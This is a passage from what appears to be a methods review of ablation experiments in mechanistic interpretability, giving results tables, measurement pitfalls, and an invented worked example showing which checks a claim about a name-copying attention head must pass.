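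| Model | AUROC | Gate | Change in wrong switches (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | Fail | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | Pass | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | Pass | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |

The negative control is weaker than it looks. Its interval includes −4.8, so the rejected direction might have had as large an effect as the accepted one. The control also comes from a different model, and ablating random directions in Qwen2.5-7B itself would have been a closer comparison.

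Aamir and Bin Adil also describe five choices that changed their measurements:

| Choice | What it changed |
|---|---|
| 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic | About one label in ten |
| Counting "gave no answer" together with "switched to a wrong answer" | In one model, which of two kinds of objection seemed to do more harm |
| Rewording an objection without asking the model to reconsider | Models disputed the premise, for example by saying that they had no friends. This explained 50–99% of apparent withdrawals |
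| Generating text with TransformerLens | Llama-3.1-8B fell into repetition loops on 13% of answers, compared with under 1% in the faster software |
| Applying a threshold designed for about 30 layers to hundreds of heads | It rejected a head with an AUROC of 0.840, although 0.821 was enough after correcting for the number of heads |

The repetition loops occurred equally often with and without the ablation, so they did not create a false effect. But they mean the Llama experiment tested a model that was behaving abnormally.

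### One claim through every check

In this invented example, a researcher mean-ablates each of a model's 144 heads on 200 IOI sentences. Ablating head 9.1 has the largest effect, lowering the logit difference from 3.50 to 2.90, and the researcher concludes that head 9.1 copies names. The search took 145 runs through the sentences, one with the model intact and one for each ablated head. The table lists the checks in order of how many extra runs they need.

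| Check | Extra runs | Number obtained | False finding excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the intact model on the CPU at the full batch size | 1 | Largest difference in any logit: 0.0001 | A hardware fault produced the baseline |
| Overwrite the head's output with itself | 1 | Change: 0.0000 | The hook changes the output by itself |
| Compare the input to the output projection with and without the ablation | 1 | 64 of 768 numbers differ, all from head 9.1 | The code ablated something else |
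| Repeat on new sentences | 2 | Effect: 0.52 | The head ranked first by luck |
| Use zero and resample ablation | 2 | Effects: 0.95 and 0.55 | The effect depends on one replacement value |
| Reverse the order of the names | 2 | Effect: 0.49 | The head copies whatever comes first |
| Use sentences that repeat a common noun | 2 | Effect: 0.04 | The head copies any repeated word |
| Apply a size-matched null, with ten shuffles | 10 | Effect: 0.06 | Any change of that size does the same harm |
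| Ablate the 11 other heads in the layer | 11 | Average effect 0.03, largest 0.12 | Removing any head does the same harm |
| Run the search on a planted network with 24 heads | 25 | The planted copying head ranks first | The method can't find a copying head |
| Scrub the hypothesis, with 20 resamplings | 100 | 74% of the head's effect survives | The head uses something other than the name |
| Ablate every other head with head 9.1 present and absent, then head 9.1 with its backups | 289 | Two backups, joint effect 2.10 | Head 9.1 does the job alone |
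| Repeat the search on 20 copies with random weights | 2,900 | Largest effect 0.04, p = 0.048 | The search finds such a head in any network |

The evidence supports a narrower claim, that head 9.1 is one of three heads that copy names. About a quarter of its effect remains unexplained. Zero ablation probably inflated the effect to 0.95, since the other two replacement values both gave a little over 0.5.

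The first nine checks take 32 runs, about a fifth as many as the search itself, so it is reasonable to expect them in every ablation paper. Most of the work is writing new sentences, and a library could automate the rest. The planted network also takes little computing time, but the researcher has to adapt the code to it. A method's developers could do this once for all its users.

The other checks depend on the claim. A claim about what a head computes needs scrubbing or an equally demanding test. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* applies a similar standard to features. It rates a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as only moderate evidence of a mechanistic role, and asks for tests of alternative pathways before calling the evidence stronger. A claim that a head works alone, or doesn't matter, needs the joint ablations. Random copies take 20 times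 as much compute as the search, so they make most sense for a new search method or a claim that depends on a trained direction.
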